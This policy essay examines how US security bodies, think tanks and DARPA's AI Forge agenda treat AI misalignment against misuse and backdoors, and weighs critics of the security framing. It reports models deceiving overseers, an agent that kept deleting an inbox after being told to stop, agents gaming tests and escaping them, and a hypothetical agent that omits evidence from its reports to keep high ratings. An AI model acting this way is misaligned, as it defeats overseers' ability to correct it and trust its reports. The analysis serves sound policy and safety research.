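In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to secure AI agents. The summary of NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits", but CAISI went on to list three kinds of risk: attacks on a model, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". It also said it did not want comments on people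 using agents to carry out cyberattacks. Here a security office included misalignment and left out a form of misuse, the reverse of what the sceptics predict.

CAISI did require that the untampered model threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", the three properties that information security has traditionally protected. The grid system qualifies because it makes electricity unavailable. A model that slants its advice so that managers will keep it running is harder to classify, because security engineers generally use "integrity" to mean that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system. A request for comments also doesn't oblige anyone to act. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the replies for NIST. Its abstract reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats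 slow adoption. The abstract does not mention misaligned objectives, although abstracts leave out a good deal.

One of those replies came from the three CNAS researchers who later wrote about sovereign agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) is mostly about hijacking. Its two national security examples are an adversary planting a malicious file to steal classified information and an adversary using a hardware backdoor to disrupt infrastructure. But the researchers also warned that alignment failures "can produce compromised agents absent any outside influence". They cited tests in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deliberately deceived the people overseeing them, and an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code then misbehaved on unrelated questions.

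Hayum and colleagues asked CAISI to encourage developers to train models to reason well about why some behaviour is wrong, and to look for misalignment throughout training. Developers would have to do this work even without an attacker, so cybersecurity language can describe misalignment without reducing it to misuse. Readers may still miss this, because "compromised" normally implies an attacker, and an official who skims the paper for its national security examples will find only adversaries.

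A label alone is poor evidence that an institution has changed what it works on. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites an episode from July 2026 as a case of loss of control, while the British AI Security Institute had logged it as a "Security Incident". The institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name the year before. A better test is whether its staff then investigate why the model did it, as well as how to tighten the network.

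### A tool that does what its operator wants

The second rewriting treats misalignment as unreliability, which suits defence ministries because they already buy equipment that has to be reliable. In May 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, published *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood. They want companies, agencies and the armed forces to use more AI agents, and they argue that justified security fears are holding these organisations back. They devote about eleven pages to adversaries who poison a model's training data or hijack an agent, and two to agents that misbehave without any adversary.

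Crovitz and colleagues' main example of misbehaviour is an agent that began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and kept going while she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. The authors compare a reliable agent to a soldier who obeys the chain of command, and they call this case a technical failure that made the agent misunderstand or disregard her instructions. These call for different investigations, because misunderstanding an instruction is an ordinary fault, but disregarding one might mean that the agent was pursuing something else.

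Suppose an army uses an AI agent to order spare parts. The agent gets 9,999 orders in 10,000 right, follows every instruction and leaks nothing. But its developers rewarded it whenever officers rated it highly, and high ratings became its goal, so it omits from its monthly reports any evidence that another system would do better. The agent is very reliable by every measure the quartermaster keeps, yet it is misaligned. A second agent has no such goal but misreads one part number in fifty, so it is unreliable because of a malfunction, like the garbled sensor readings on the grid.

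An agent that hides evidence is also unreliable if reliability covers everything an operator wants, since officers want honest reports. In practice, though, engineers measure reliability statistically, against a task. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or 0.03% after 10,000 trials. This calculation assumes that the system will behave in the field as it did in the trials. A model that recognises trials and behaves differently in them breaks that assumption, and running more of the same trials doesn't help.

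This matters wherever a model's power depends on its reliability. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum on forthcoming guidance for American defence and intelligence agencies, proposes that only "sufficiently reliable" models should gain more control over strategic decisions, infrastructure and defence systems. Such a rule would hold back the spare-parts agent only if testers checked for hidden goals as well as wrong orders.

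Obedience can also cause harm. An agent that follows a corrupt officer's orders exactly is reliable for that officer, but the result is misuse. An agency that asks only for obedience has no protection against such misuse.

Still, recasting misalignment as a reliability problem preserves more alignment research than the wording implies. Crovitz and colleagues want Congress to spend around $50 million a year on interpretability, which studies why a model produces what it does; control, which develops ways to monitor and constrain agents; and robustness against attack. The first two would be useful even without an attacker, and interpretability might reveal what goal the spare-parts agent was pursuing. They also want the research to last for several years, "insulated from future political turnover". University researchers could do much the same work under the heading of reliability as under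 alignment. The danger comes when money runs short and a programme manager has to choose between explaining a model's goals and raising its score on orders filled.

### Only the enemy's machine

The third rewriting attributes the danger to a foreign government. Crovitz and colleagues describe poisoned models that behave normally until a hidden trigger makes them dangerous, and they fear that American companies could unwittingly train "sleeper agents" for the Chinese Communist Party. Apart from the Party's role, this closely resembles a misaligned model that behaves well under inspection. But the remedies differ a great deal. To prevent poisoning, they propose tighter security for staff, data centres and training data, and they note that over 40% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. Tighter security would not reveal a goal that a model acquired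 from the way its own developer scored it. Their proposal for better audits before release might, because an auditor who looks for strange behaviour can find it whatever the cause.

In the real-world case they give, a lone Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The case shows that poisoning a model is possible without a hostile state's backing.

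The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, also cited a foreign precedent in its response to CAISI's request. Its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likens feeding an agent bad instructions to "reflexive control", a Cold War-era Russian technique for tricking people into acting against their own interests. The analogy fits hijacking, which does involve someone tricking the agent.

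Neither think tank claims that only an adversary's AI is dangerous, and Crovitz and colleagues plainly say otherwise. But a government could still act as if it were true, by funding only inspections of Chinese models and defences against Chinese hackers. This would be the worst of the three outcomes for addressing misalignment, because a reliability programme at least examines a country's own systems.

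An argument about misalignment can include foreign conflict and still treat misalignment as the danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* hypothesises that wars and crises outside the great powers make misaligned systems more likely to enter service and to be given riskier powers, while people have less chance to notice a problem. A defence ministry would recognise that concern, even though the misaligned system may be its own.

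### Insiders, bombs and viruses

Defenders of the security frame reply that security bodies have always dealt with more than foreign enemies. In 2016, DHS asked RAND to assess natural and man-made hazards together so that the department could set priorities among them (RAND 2018). In its guidance, UK Government Security tells people who run government services to record whether each threat is malicious or accidental. Closer precedents exist, though some are stronger than others.

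Of the familiar security threats, insider threats most resemble misalignment. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told CAISI that an agent with misaligned objectives could become a "synthetic insider threat". Like a disloyal employee, such an agent already has authorized access, and it can do harm through a series of small steps that each look legitimate. Agencies that monitor their own trusted staff already accept that threats can come from inside.

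But insider-threat staff look for human warning signs, such as debts, grudges and unexplained foreign contacts, and they rely on colleagues to notice when somebody changes. The Future of Life Institute points out that an AI agent has no social life in which anything could look odd. It also has no career to lose. A disloyal clerk usually acts alone, whereas an organisation may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. Investigators do gain one advantage, since they can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times. If misalignment is treated as an insider threat, a security agency's existing insider-threat staff could handle it, but they would need new methods.

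The US response to nuclear accidents is the best evidence that a military can treat its own equipment as a danger, even when no enemy is involved. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later judged that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a weapon in normal conditions have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating by accident over its lifetime. Weapons laboratories have worked on preventing accidental detonation ever since, under presidents of both parties.

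That is an encouraging precedent for durability. It is weaker evidence about fidelity, because a bomb that goes off by accident has malfunctioned and is not pursuing an aim. Engineers could state exactly what the bomb should do, which was nothing until it received the right signals, but nobody can write down everything an AI agent should and should not do. The government also owned the bombs and paid for their design, whereas private companies own most advanced AI systems.

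Security institutions have already had to divide money between deliberate biological attacks and natural outbreaks. A natural outbreak resembles misalignment in that nobody intends it and the virus can evolve around vaccines and treatments. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress set up Project BioShield in 2004 with $5.6 billion for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents. Before the programme could buy a product, DHS had to find that the agent posed a "material threat", and much of the early spending went on anthrax and smallpox. Deliberate attacks took priority over natural outbreaks, as misuse would over misalignment on this argument. In 2006, however, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which gave natural outbreaks a firmer place in the same system.

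So security institutions can later take up threats they first dropped, but in this case it took a second law. Supporters of that law could also point to natural epidemics that had killed millions, such as the 1918 influenza. Advocates of work on misalignment can point to tests in which models behaved deceptively and to some alarming incidents, but to nothing on that scale.

### The agent as a suspect

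Another way to keep misalignment in a threat assessment is to list the AI system itself as a threat actor. A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents does this for systems that could run long hacking campaigns without supervision. It sets the threshold at what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. The report describes these agents first as weapons that states and criminals would want, and then as "novel threat actors" if their operators lose control of them.

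The report gives three ways this could happen: misalignment, an adversary who takes over the agent, and unforeseen interactions among many agents. Its example of misalignment is an agent that is meant to disrupt a foreign military network but spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. The report also includes a fictional story set in 2029, in which American intelligence agencies lose a prototype during a test. Months later, an unknown attacker begins targeting cloud companies, and Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report the same attacker in their own companies' networks. The mistake is believable because analysts facing an unexplained attack will look for a culprit among the groups they already know.

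The paper treats rogue agents as more speculative than agents used by criminals and states, but it still recommends that defence and intelligence agencies fund research to prevent loss of control, including "high-assurance alignment". An agency that took this advice would be working on unintended goals in its own systems, a problem that can arise without a foreign attacker.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies the same idea to intelligence gathering, with a profile of a misaligned agent that has escaped human control. The profile is necessary because existing frameworks assume that a threat actor has human motives, works at human speed and belongs to an organisation with human limits. The paper uses the term "threat actor" for the structured vocabulary that comes with it, and warns readers not to take it as a claim that AI systems have intentions as people do, but a two-page briefing for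 a minister may omit that warning.

The bigger limitation is that this kind of threat actor exists only after people have lost control. An intelligence agency can then look for its traces as it would for a criminal group's, but alignment research has to happen earlier, inside the companies that train the models.

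## The case that a security frame does harm

Some critics think the security frame does harm even when officials understand the warning. They blame it for weak regulation, poor engineering standards, secret decisions and the growing power of a few companies. But they disagree with one another. Some fear that competing governments will build AI nobody can control, while others think the AI industry has talked the public into that fear. Some complain that the frame keeps the state from regulating, and others that it gives a president too much power.

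### Regulation as surrender

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief think every month gained does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri argues that legislators could normally choose strict rules, loose ones or something in between, but if they think national survival depends on winning the race, leniency becomes "the only patriotic option".

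Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, a federal strategy it was preparing, and the large developers sent submissions.

| Company | How it invoked security or rivalry | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and no patchwork of state rules |
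| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China's work on "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and more government capacity to assess powerful models |
| Amazon | "Our economic and national security interests" | Policies that favour "technological dynamism and open markets" |

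OpenAI and Google fit the argument best because both used national security as a reason to keep states from regulating AI. Anthropic fits it less well because it also asked for more government testing. All three might have opposed a patchwork of state laws anyway, so the submissions show how companies argue but not whether their arguments work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but it never became law.

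Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice would make a country safer even on its own terms. It would do so only if it produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers down, and the faster country was the safer one. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. At that rate it would have closed within another four months, but it did not. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) still said three American developers had "a clear lead". Much of the research on the cost of rules is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

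The third condition matters most here. Abiri expects deregulation to help propagandists and hackers first, then people who want biological weapons, and eventually to leave states with AI systems they cannot control. This is itself a security argument, so the objection is to one kind of security frame, in which the danger is a rival getting ahead. The company requests in the table all use that frame, and none of them is about loss of control.

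An advocate could reply that a security frame built on loss of control gives governments a reason to regulate. *AI Emergency Preparedness* used national security to justify demanding an "affirmative safety case" from developers of the riskiest models, and perhaps banning the open release of their weights. In June 2026 an American administration that had promised to leave the industry alone began restricting the release of leading models because of security fears. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the president's June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing but created the testing benchmark such a system would need.

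This is good evidence that security language can lead to controls on companies, though the worry was mainly about misuse of models' hacking abilities. It also produced few general rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a White House that intervened case by case while still opposing AI regulation.

Advocates cannot fully control which framing officials hear. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, cast the United States as the defender of the free world in a race to superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a story helps create the dangerous world it describes. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to speed up work on AGI. Speeding up that work could bring loss of control closer.

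Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who mention that recommendation, think the outcome depends mostly on how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose. For instance, making companies guard model weights against Chinese spies also keeps the models from terrorists. Abiri's argument would apply to loss of control if legislators who accept the danger still vote against binding rules at home because of China. It would fail there if a legislature was unpersuaded by ordinary safety arguments but then required tests for misalignment because of the danger.

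### Standards older than AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies, and organisations that warn of existential risk, of co-opting the word "safety" and replacing proven methods of safety engineering with vague ones of their own. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies.

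The older methods come partly from the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought experts should calculate a technology's risks and society should decide, through its institutions, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people accept in everyday life.

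Engineers also set targets for safety devices. If a device fails with probability *p* when needed, it reduces the risk by a factor of 1/*p*. The strictest of four standard grades, Safety Integrity Level 4, requires a *p* between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, while the loosest allows up to 1 in 10. An emergency cut-off for an AI system that runs a city's grid would need such a target.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies still use the term but no longer limit it to a particular system and use. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a "robustness target set based on a safety case". This is backwards, because the target has to exist before anyone can show that a system meets it. Companies also propose in their frameworks to argue that a model will not "cause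 large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be.

They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, usually with no particular use in mind. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against the requirements for its type, rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on general puzzles does not show that it can safely select targets or run a power station.

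Khlaaf and Myers West see a security problem because armed forces are adopting these models. An officer who manages risk may read "safety case" and assume that the usual proof exists. Military systems built on commercial models also inherit those models' weaknesses, including supply chains through which an enemy could tamper with the training data. The US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The United States could adopt equipment that fails in war while trying to stay ahead of China.

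The criticism of the companies' vocabulary is convincing, but the argument that talk of existential risk caused the decline is weaker. The main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed generative AI with broad capability evaluations rather than traditional methods. Haste and commercial enthusiasm could explain that choice without any fear of extinction. Starr's own career also shows that strict limits can emerge during an arms race.

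Alignment researchers have a better reply. The older methods work well when engineers can list the ways a device might fail and estimate how often each will happen. But engineers cannot get that estimate from tests if a model behaves differently when it is tested, as with the army's spare-parts agent.

Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that safety, unlike alignment, is about the harm a system does rather than what it intends. But their definition of safety includes harm "due to the system intent itself", so it covers the grid system that cut off a district and silenced the alarm. Engineers doing a traditional hazard analysis would ask what happens if the alarm stays silent for any reason, and might then wire it separately from the AI. That could protect the district better than another test of the model. This approach would help less with a general-purpose model inside an AI company, where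 nobody has fixed in advance what the model will be used for.

Defence contracts can show whether the objection is right. It is right if ministries accept general evaluations from AI suppliers but would require a stated failure limit from any other supplier. If ministries keep the old limits and add tests for unintended goals, AI safety has not displaced any existing requirement.

### Secret tests and wide discretion

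AI systems are hard to understand even when anyone can examine them, and security agencies work largely in secret. The law scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in a 2025 book that makes the most careful version of this objection. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) explains how it weakens each of the usual checks on a government. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn that AI played a part in an incident, and so may not know what to investigate. Laws that require a president to report to Congress mostly cover separate events, such as covert operations, but an AI system may run continuously in the background.

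A security frame can do harm even when everyone acts in good faith. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that secrecy can encourage "sloppiness, group think, and other confounding habits".

Deeks was writing about AI that security agencies use, but the executive order of June 2026 raised the same problem for models that companies sell to the public. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the government will review. The government then gets 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to "trusted partners". The order does not define that term, specify how long the partners may have the model to themselves, or guarantee that the public will ever get it.

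The process is officially voluntary, but the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress says this amounts to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. It gives the hypothetical example of a president secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee.

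That example is hypothetical, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives a real one. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

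The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for reviews in August 2026 but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing to obtain information about the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the framework was still not public and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

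For work on misalignment, the most likely harm is to outside research. University researchers cannot check a benchmark they are not allowed to see, or study a model that only trusted partners have. Even the people who train a model may be shut out, because most of them have no security clearance, as a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out. This harm is inferred from how the system works and has not been measured, but it is a serious worry because outsiders have less reason than a developer or its government partner to overlook a flaw.

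Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A published test of hacking ability might teach people to hack, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But companies also keep secrets. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looks at advanced models that developers use internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. It warns that people could lose control of such a model, or that a small group could use one to gain power unnoticed. If an agency had the right to inspect these models, someone outside the company would know about them.

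The stronger reply is that a government can use security powers under ordinary legal checks. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is responsible. Patel points out that the government already publishes redacted opinions from the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, so it can probably reveal more about AI than it does.

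These proposals would keep the security frame and remove much of the harm. It is less certain that a government would adopt them, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list secrecy among the measures that threat language tends to justify. The administration could weaken the objection by publishing the framework and giving developers a way to appeal. If the rules stay secret for years, and Congress and outside researchers still can't find out why a model was held back, the critics will have been right even if every decision was sensible.

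### Too speculative, or too convenient

Other critics doubt that loss of control belongs on a list of threats. Their criticism increased in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another researcher at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) called the press coverage a "misdirection" from the deadlier problem of American regulators that no longer worked.

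The next month, the science writer Philip Ball went further, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction, and that journalists accepted it because they assumed the people making the technology must know best. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises a study which argues that physical, social and political limits would stop an AI system from becoming all-powerful, and that AI is a collection of separate applications that existing laws cover.

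Ball is right that building a model does not make someone an expert on extinction, and Hubinger's figure is hard to check. But a warning can benefit a company and still be correct, and the industry did not invent the fear. Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling an AI product.

Events in 2026 count against the broadest version of this scepticism. That summer, AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real systems, so unintended behaviour with victims outside the laboratory is no longer speculative. Existing laws against hacking also did not stop a general-purpose agent from breaking into someone's network. Human extinction remains as speculative as before, because none of those agents put itself permanently beyond control.

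An AI system does not have to be all-powerful to cause the serious but recoverable harm that Apollo Research calls bounded loss of control. The physical and social limits that sceptics cite are good reasons to doubt the worst outcome, but much weaker reasons to doubt this one. The sceptics will look right if incidents stay brief and traceable to careless set-ups as agents take on longer tasks with wider access, and wrong if agents outside tests start resisting correction without being told to.

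Even people who take existential risk from AI seriously may think that more urgent AI risks should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on the urgent risks but make sure they understand the existential one. Bode's complaint about regulators applies to both kinds of risk. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration had cut the federal cybersecurity agency's staff by a third before giving it part of the job of testing frontier models. An agency in that state would struggle to deal with ordinary hackers, and a misaligned model would be harder still.

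The last suspicion is that the largest companies like the security frame because it protects their position. Under the June order, agencies were to design the review framework "with AI developers", and Just Security points out that the order named no other group. The leading firms could help choose the trusted partners, become trusted partners themselves and leave out smaller rivals. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the president's later accord with AI companies lets them decide the scope of their own oversight.

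This can be true even if Abiri is right that companies appeal to security to escape regulation, because a company may fight rules that a state legislature writes but welcome rules that it helps to write.

The measures of 2026 hurt the leading companies first. The government blocked models from Anthropic, one of the companies that had warned most about AI's dangers. OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limit as "bad news". This is evidence against the suspicion that the companies had captured the process, since they would hardly have asked for such measures. Still, an established firm can survive a short delay more easily than a newcomer can manage without allies in government.

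The eventual rules will be better evidence than anyone's motives of whether the security frame served the leading AI companies. It will have served them if the rules require only what those companies already do, at a cost smaller firms cannot afford. It would be much harder to argue that the frame served them if the rules let an independent body test their models for unintended goals and stop a release, while exempting small developers whose models cannot do comparable harm.

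## From the AI Action Plan to a defence research programme

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, a few months after AI companies had submitted their advice. President Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security signed it. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and most of its recommendations are about winning that race. But a short item on its ninth page covers research into interpretability, control and robustness. That item led to AI Forge, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with two civilian partners. Both the plan and the programme's first research agenda are public, so anyone can compare how they treat misalignment.

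### What the White House asked for

According to the item, engineers understand in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The White House was concerned that such models are therefore difficult to use in defence or in other work "where lives are at stake". Breakthroughs in research on this problem would let the country make fuller use of AI in national security.

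The White House recommended three actions. DARPA should start a technology development programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The government should prioritise the same subjects in its next national plan for AI research. Several departments should also organise a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The Action Plan does not define "use control". In American nuclear weapons policy the phrase means preventing unauthorised use, so even here "control" may be about people rather than models. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out that the Action Plan recommends actions but does not order them.

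Nothing in the item suggests that a model might have goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is a different problem from unpredictability. Engineers who had watched the grid system cut off the same district ten times could predict the eleventh, and the system would still be misaligned. A chatbot that occasionally invents a court case is unpredictable, but it need not be pursuing a goal. Research into why models behave as they do would help with both problems, but the White House's reason for it does not require anyone to look for unintended goals. In the plan's introduction, the White House does tell the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is broad enough that it could include misalignment or almost any other risk. By the test of uptake, misalignment had not yet entered policy through this item.

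Readers interpreted the item according to their own concerns. Breaking Defense connected it with models that "hallucinate" falsehoods, a reliability problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, counted it among the provisions that "increase oversight and mitigate risks". MacKenzie wrote in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that research on interpretability and control was one of the proposals ARI had shared with the administration, so advocates may have helped put the item in the AI Action Plan. But MacKenzie said the same of six other proposals, and the Gladstone plan had asked for public money for alignment research a year earlier, so it is hard to credit any one group.

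Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote that by focusing on the race with China, the plan played down "a possible shared competitor in future", meaning powerful AI systems outside any human's control. They suggested that the United States and China might agree to preserve features that make today's models easier to control, such as reasoning written out in human language. O'Brien nevertheless welcomed the DARPA item.

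### The other item, on dangerous models

The plan has a separate item on evaluating frontier models, under the heading of diplomacy and security. The interpretability item comes under innovation.

The White House warns in the evaluation item that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks". It names cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI is to work with developers to test American models for these risks, partly because foreign adversaries will soon have models similar to today's American ones. It is also to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and "other malicious behavior".

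Most of this work would have little purpose without an attacker. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen measures what the model could do for a terrorist, and a search for backdoors looks for something a person put there. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed both items but listed them separately, and they rest on different arguments. The White House treated the dangers of frontier models mainly as things people might do with them, and ignorance of how models work as an obstacle to using them. An advocate who wanted the government to see misalignment as a threat would have needed it to connect that ignorance to those dangers.

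### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to a research agenda in June, *AI Forge*, which says that the participants reached a consensus on the problems and that DARPA also talked to people who had written the Action Plan. A footnote quotes the plan's sentence about a DARPA programme.

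The agenda is a guide for university teams that want funding. It sets out fifteen challenges, five for each of the three subjects in the plan. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

| Challenge | What DARPA wants researchers to provide | Connection to unintended goals |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability 1 | Ways to predict and audit a model's decisions from the internal mechanisms that cause them | Could show which goal lay behind a decision |
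| Interpretability 2 | The root cause of a failure that built up over many steps, found without looking inside the model | Includes gradual drift in behaviour |
| Interpretability 3 | Automatic explanations for different kinds of user, with checks that they are true | Guards against explanations that deceive |
| Interpretability 4 | A way to trace how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory | Direct |
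| Interpretability 5 | Ways to check scientific results from AI that knows more than the experts | Slight, since the main concern is whether the results are right |
| Control 1 | Models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high | Direct |
| Control 2 | A verifiable record of where each part of an AI system came from, including parts made by other AI | Some, because misalignment can pass between systems |
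| Control 3 | Secure containers that limit what an agent can do and what information it can pass on | Direct |
| Control 4 | Ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working | Direct |
| Control 5 | Tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use | Direct |
| Robustness 1 | Models that withstand poisoned training data | Slight, though tests for hidden behaviour might help |
| Robustness 2 | Defences against attackers who keep probing and adapting | None |
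| Robustness 3 | Groups of agents that keep working after an enemy has taken over some of them | None |
| Robustness 4 | Models that can learn from new data in the field without an enemy corrupting them | None |
| Robustness 5 | Common measures of how well a system resists attack | None |

All five robustness challenges assume an attacker. The other ten would still need solving if nobody ever attacked an AI system, and five of those directly concern agents whose goals or behaviour depart from what people intended. Which challenges belong in each group is partly a matter of judgement, since tracing the cause of a long failure, for instance, might lead to an unintended goal or to a corrupted file. But misalignment clearly has a larger place in the research agenda than it had in the Action Plan.

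### Comparing the wording

| Subject | White House, July 2025 | DARPA, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Nobody can reliably explain a model's outputs | Many failures are "failures of intent" |
| Meaning of AI control | Not defined | Techniques for systems that "reliably execute human intent" |
| A model's own goals | Not mentioned in the item | An agent's "learned goals diverge from operator intent" |
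| Testing | A hackathon | Red-teaming for "deception and goal drift" |
| More capable future systems | Not mentioned in the item | "maintaining meaningful human control" over them |
| Purpose | Fuller use of AI in national security | "American AI dominance" through secure and reliable systems |

DARPA introduces its first control challenge by saying that many AI failures are not ordinary software bugs. It then names two ways a system can depart from what people want. One is goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. The grid operator who rewarded low reserve costs made this mistake.

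The other is goal misgeneralization, which DARPA defines as a learned capability that works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean instead that the capability still works in the new situation but serves the wrong goal. Suppose the operator rewarded the grid system for supplying everybody as cheaply as possible, but trained it in a mild year, when the cheapest arrangement always supplied everybody. The system might learn only to cut costs. In a heatwave, a system that fails in DARPA's sense would balance the load badly and black out the city, while one that fails in the researchers' sense would balance the load expertly but cut off one district to save money.

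The first system is unreliable and the second is misaligned. The definition appears in a passage about failures of intent, so DARPA may have just drafted it loosely. But an applicant could satisfy it with fairly ordinary work on making models perform well in unfamiliar conditions.

The challenge on secure containers addresses misalignment much more clearly. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, either because of "internal misalignment", where its learned goals differ from its operator's intentions, or because unexpected behaviour emerges during long tasks. Neither cause involves an attacker. DARPA gives the example of an AI scientist that exhibits "rogue behavior", and the container would have to prevent it from doing physical or digital harm.

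In the challenge on testing, DARPA warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test environment and "game" the results. It wants testers to disrupt an agent's surroundings and look for deception. Such tests might catch an agent like the army's spare-parts agent, which hid evidence that another system was better.

A defence agency added misalignment after the White House had left it out. Sceptics of the security frame predict the opposite, that misalignment will disappear when a warning reaches a security institution. The most likely explanation is the people involved. AI companies employ researchers who use terms like "goal misgeneralization" every day, and eight of those companies were at the workshop. CAISI, a partner in the programme, had already asked the public about untampered models that pursue misaligned objectives.

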